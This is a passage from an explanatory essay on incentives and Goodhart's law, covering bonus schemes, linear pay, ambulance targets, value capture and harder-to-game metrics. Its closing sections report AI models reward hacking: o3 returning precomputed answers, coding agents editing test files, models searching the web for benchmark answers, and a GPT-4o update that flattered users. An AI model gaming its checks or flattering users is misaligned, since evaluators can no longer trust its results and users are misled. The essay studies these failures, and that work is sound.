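Randomised trials are rare in this field, but Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024) describes one at 294 car dealerships, with $66 million in bonuses. Some dealerships, chosen at random, received their bonuses in advance and the others afterwards. Total sales were lower with payment in advance, although the idea behind it was that people work harder to avoid losing money than to gain it. The car models were in two groups, and the drop came from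 the group with the small bonus. The trial varied the timing of payment, so it does not compare thresholds with other ways of paying.

### The case for linear pay

In 1987, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave an argument for paying people in proportion to output. In their model, a worker continuously adjusts how hard to work over a period and can see the results so far. A bonus for reaching a target gives this worker a strong incentive when the target is near, but none once it is met or out of reach. Holmström and Milgrom proved that if conditions stay the same throughout and the worker's attitude to risk does not depend on wealth, the best contract gives the same incentive at every moment, so pay is a linear function of total output.

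The slope of the line comes from a short calculation. Let output be effort e plus random noise with variance σ², and let pay be s + b × output. Effort costs the worker ce²/2, so the worker chooses e = b/c. If r measures how much the worker dislikes risk, the uncertainty in pay costs the worker rb²σ²/2, and the employer has to make up for it through the fixed part s. The total benefit to both sides is

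b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2,

which is highest at

b = 1 / (1 + rcσ²).

With no noise, the worker keeps the full value of each extra unit. If rcσ² equals 1, the worker keeps half. The remedy for a noisy measure in this model is to reduce the worker's share, so pay rises more slowly but still rises with every increment.

Even without a jump in pay, a change in the commission rate can affect when salespeople close deals. Many software companies pay a rate that rises with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first £1 million and 10% after that. Two deals of £1 million each earn £150,000 if they close in the same quarter and £100,000 if they close in different ones. Larkin (2014) found in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* that salespeople at a leading software company offered much lower prices to close deals in the quarters that paid them best. The mispricing cost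 the company 6–8% of its revenue. Kwak (2014) reports in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that the data covered nearly 8,000 deals and 412 salespeople.

In 2017 England moved its ambulance targets closer to a linear measure of response time. Services now aim to reach the most urgent calls in seven minutes on average, and nine in ten of them within 15 minutes. The clock stops when the right kind of vehicle arrives. An average gives credit for every minute saved, and cutting one response from 8.2 to 7.9 minutes barely changes it. But services have consistently missed the targets since early 2021, according to Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025), so the better-designed measure did not by itself make responses fast enough.

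Linear pay also rewards every measurable increment, which is a drawback if the measure omits part of the goal. The pharmaceutical company wanted its salespeople to visit doctors, which builds loyalty over the long term, as well as pharmacies, which place the orders. Orders determined the bonus or commission. Visits to doctors earned nothing extra, but the company penalised salespeople who made fewer than a quarterly minimum, usually by withholding a share of their bonus or commission. After the switch to commissions, average daily visits to doctors fell from 10.1 to 7.9, while visits to pharmacies rose from 4.9 to 6.7. This shift was greatest among salespeople who met their quota.

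| Average daily visits | Before meeting the quota | After meeting the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, bonus plan | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Doctors, commission plan | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Pharmacies, bonus plan | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Pharmacies, commission plan | 6.3 | 8.5 |

Once extra sales earned them nothing, the salespeople on the bonus plan turned to visits, which the proxy left out. They reported the visits themselves, although managers made random checks. This is some of the best field evidence that limiting a reward can protect a part of the goal that earns no reward. The result depended on the salespeople having another useful task that the company expected them to do. A system with no such task, or no reason to do it, would not necessarily turn to anything useful.

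### Value capture

The salespeople knew that the company wanted more than orders. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can forget the difference between a measure and the goal behind it. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. A person might take up exercise for health and enjoyment, buy a step counter, and end up caring mostly about the number of steps.

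In terms of Goodhart's law, the person's goal has moved closer to the proxy. This shift removes the usual safeguard. Someone who still wants to be healthy can notice that a high step count is ruining their knees and stop, but someone who now wants steps sees nothing wrong. The shift also makes the damage harder to study, because captured people would say in a survey that everything was going well.

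Nguyen explains value capture by the loss of detail in institutional metrics. An institution needs numbers that mean the same thing to people who don't know the local circumstances, so it leaves those circumstances out. Clear scores are also attractive because they settle hard questions about what matters and how much. Neither reason requires a continuous scale, and a hospital manager could become as attached to a three-star rating as a runner to a step count. Nguyen supports the account with examples and argument, but measurement would be needed to establish how often value capture happens and whether people recover when the metric is removed.

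### Metrics that are harder to game

David Manheim's *Building Less-Flawed Metrics* (2023) discusses practical remedies for the problems Goodhart's law describes, including using several measures at once, keeping some details secret, and adding randomness.

Using several measures helps when gaming one of them shows up in another. Gaming of the four-hour limit showed up in the survey of emergency patients, because hospitals could not edit the patients' answers. Using several measures helps less if they all come from the same records or all omit the same thing. At the eye clinic, a second measure of new patients' waiting times would not have protected follow-up appointments, which neither measure would have covered.

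Secrecy works only until people work out the measure, and it conflicts with the public's interest in knowing how officials judge a service. Bevan and Hood propose a compromise in which the authorities publish the procedure in advance and the details only afterwards. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on or what speed triggers them.

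A random cut-off also changes the shape of the incentive. Suppose that inspectors wait until the year is over and then draw the ambulance time limit at random between six and ten minutes. A response that took T minutes, with T in that range, counts with probability

(10 − T)/4.

Each minute saved therefore raises the chance of passing by 25 percentage points, whether the response time drops from ten minutes to nine or from seven to six. Over that range, a pass/fail measure with a random cut-off gives the same average incentive as a continuous score. The random cut-off removes the special value of 7.9 minutes over 8.1, but it also rewards every small reduction in response time again.

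None of this prevents lying, since a false time of five minutes would meet any cut-off. Bevan and Hood point out that much of the data for the English ratings came from the organisations being rated, and that nobody audited it systematically. Random checks can deter falsification at a modest cost. If a false entry gains someone £1,000 and the penalty is £20,000, checking slightly more than one entry in 20 makes the expected penalty larger than the gain. Bevan and Hood expect such measures to reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

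### AI systems that game their tests

AI systems that write software also tamper with the measures used to judge them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared two sets of tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). RE-Bench tasks involve machine-learning research and give a numerical score, such as how fast a program runs, while HCAST tasks are mostly pass/fail. OpenAI's o3 model gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts at RE-Bench (about 30%) and 8 of 1,087 attempts at HCAST (0.7%). In one task that asked for a faster program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it instead of computing it.

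The ratio of about 40 to 1 may not be due to continuous scores alone. In RE-Bench, the model could also usually see the code that calculated its score, which METR considers a likely reason for the difference. A model that can read the scoring code can look for weaknesses in it, and one that can also run the code can immediately test whether a trick works. Cheating may also be easier to detect with numerical scores, because an impossibly fast run time is suspicious, while a false pass looks like any other pass. To separate these effects, evaluators could give models the same tasks with numerical and pass/fail scores, and show the scoring code to half of the models in each group.

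Pass/fail tests do not prevent gaming when the model can access them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, found explicit reward hacking by two widely used coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of these and Google's Gemini CLI. To detect reward hacking, the researchers looked for edited test files, ran extra tests the models had not seen, and had a language model judge the solutions. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little.

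Models also find answers outside the task. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the company Scale AI caught models using internet search to look up answers to benchmark questions. Blocking access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. Changing the scoring scale would not have helped because the answers were correct, so the evaluators had to block the source.

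Researchers can examine this case more closely than the ambulance case, because they can read everything the model did and check whether the program works. The results still depend heavily on what the model can see and change in each test, so a rate from one benchmark does not apply to everyday use.

### Small preferences in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

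A small change in weights can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.80 on the main reward and 0.60 on expected user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.78 and 0.75. If approval is added with a weight of 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.860 to 0.855. With a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer leads by 0.93 to 0.92. Each user's verdict had only two levels, and the problem was what the verdict measured.

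Before the full release, OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. This was a controlled comparison under real conditions, which studies of ambulances and schools lack. But it measured users' approval, which was part of the proxy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the numbers were good. It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI has not published a test of each one alone.

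In 2026, OpenAI explained why its models had started to mention goblins and similar creatures so often, even though nobody had asked for them. It traced the mentions, which were individually harmless, to the training of an optional "nerdy" personality, in which the reward favoured metaphors about creatures. The behaviour then spread to responses outside that personality.

Training can turn a slight preference in the reward into a conspicuous habit. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(reward/λ). If responses with a certain habit score 0.01 higher than otherwise identical ones, the odds of the habit rise by a factor of e^(0.01/λ). A smaller λ allows stronger optimisation, so with this same preference, a habit that starts in 1% of responses reaches 2.7% when λ is 0.01 and 60% when λ is 0.002.

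If the scores are spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest tenth preserves an advantage of 0.01 on average, because the extra 0.01 moves one response in ten over a rounding boundary and raises its score by 0.1. Rounding removes the advantage only if the scores lie well away from the boundaries, as they may when quality comes in distinct levels and the reward model's errors are small.
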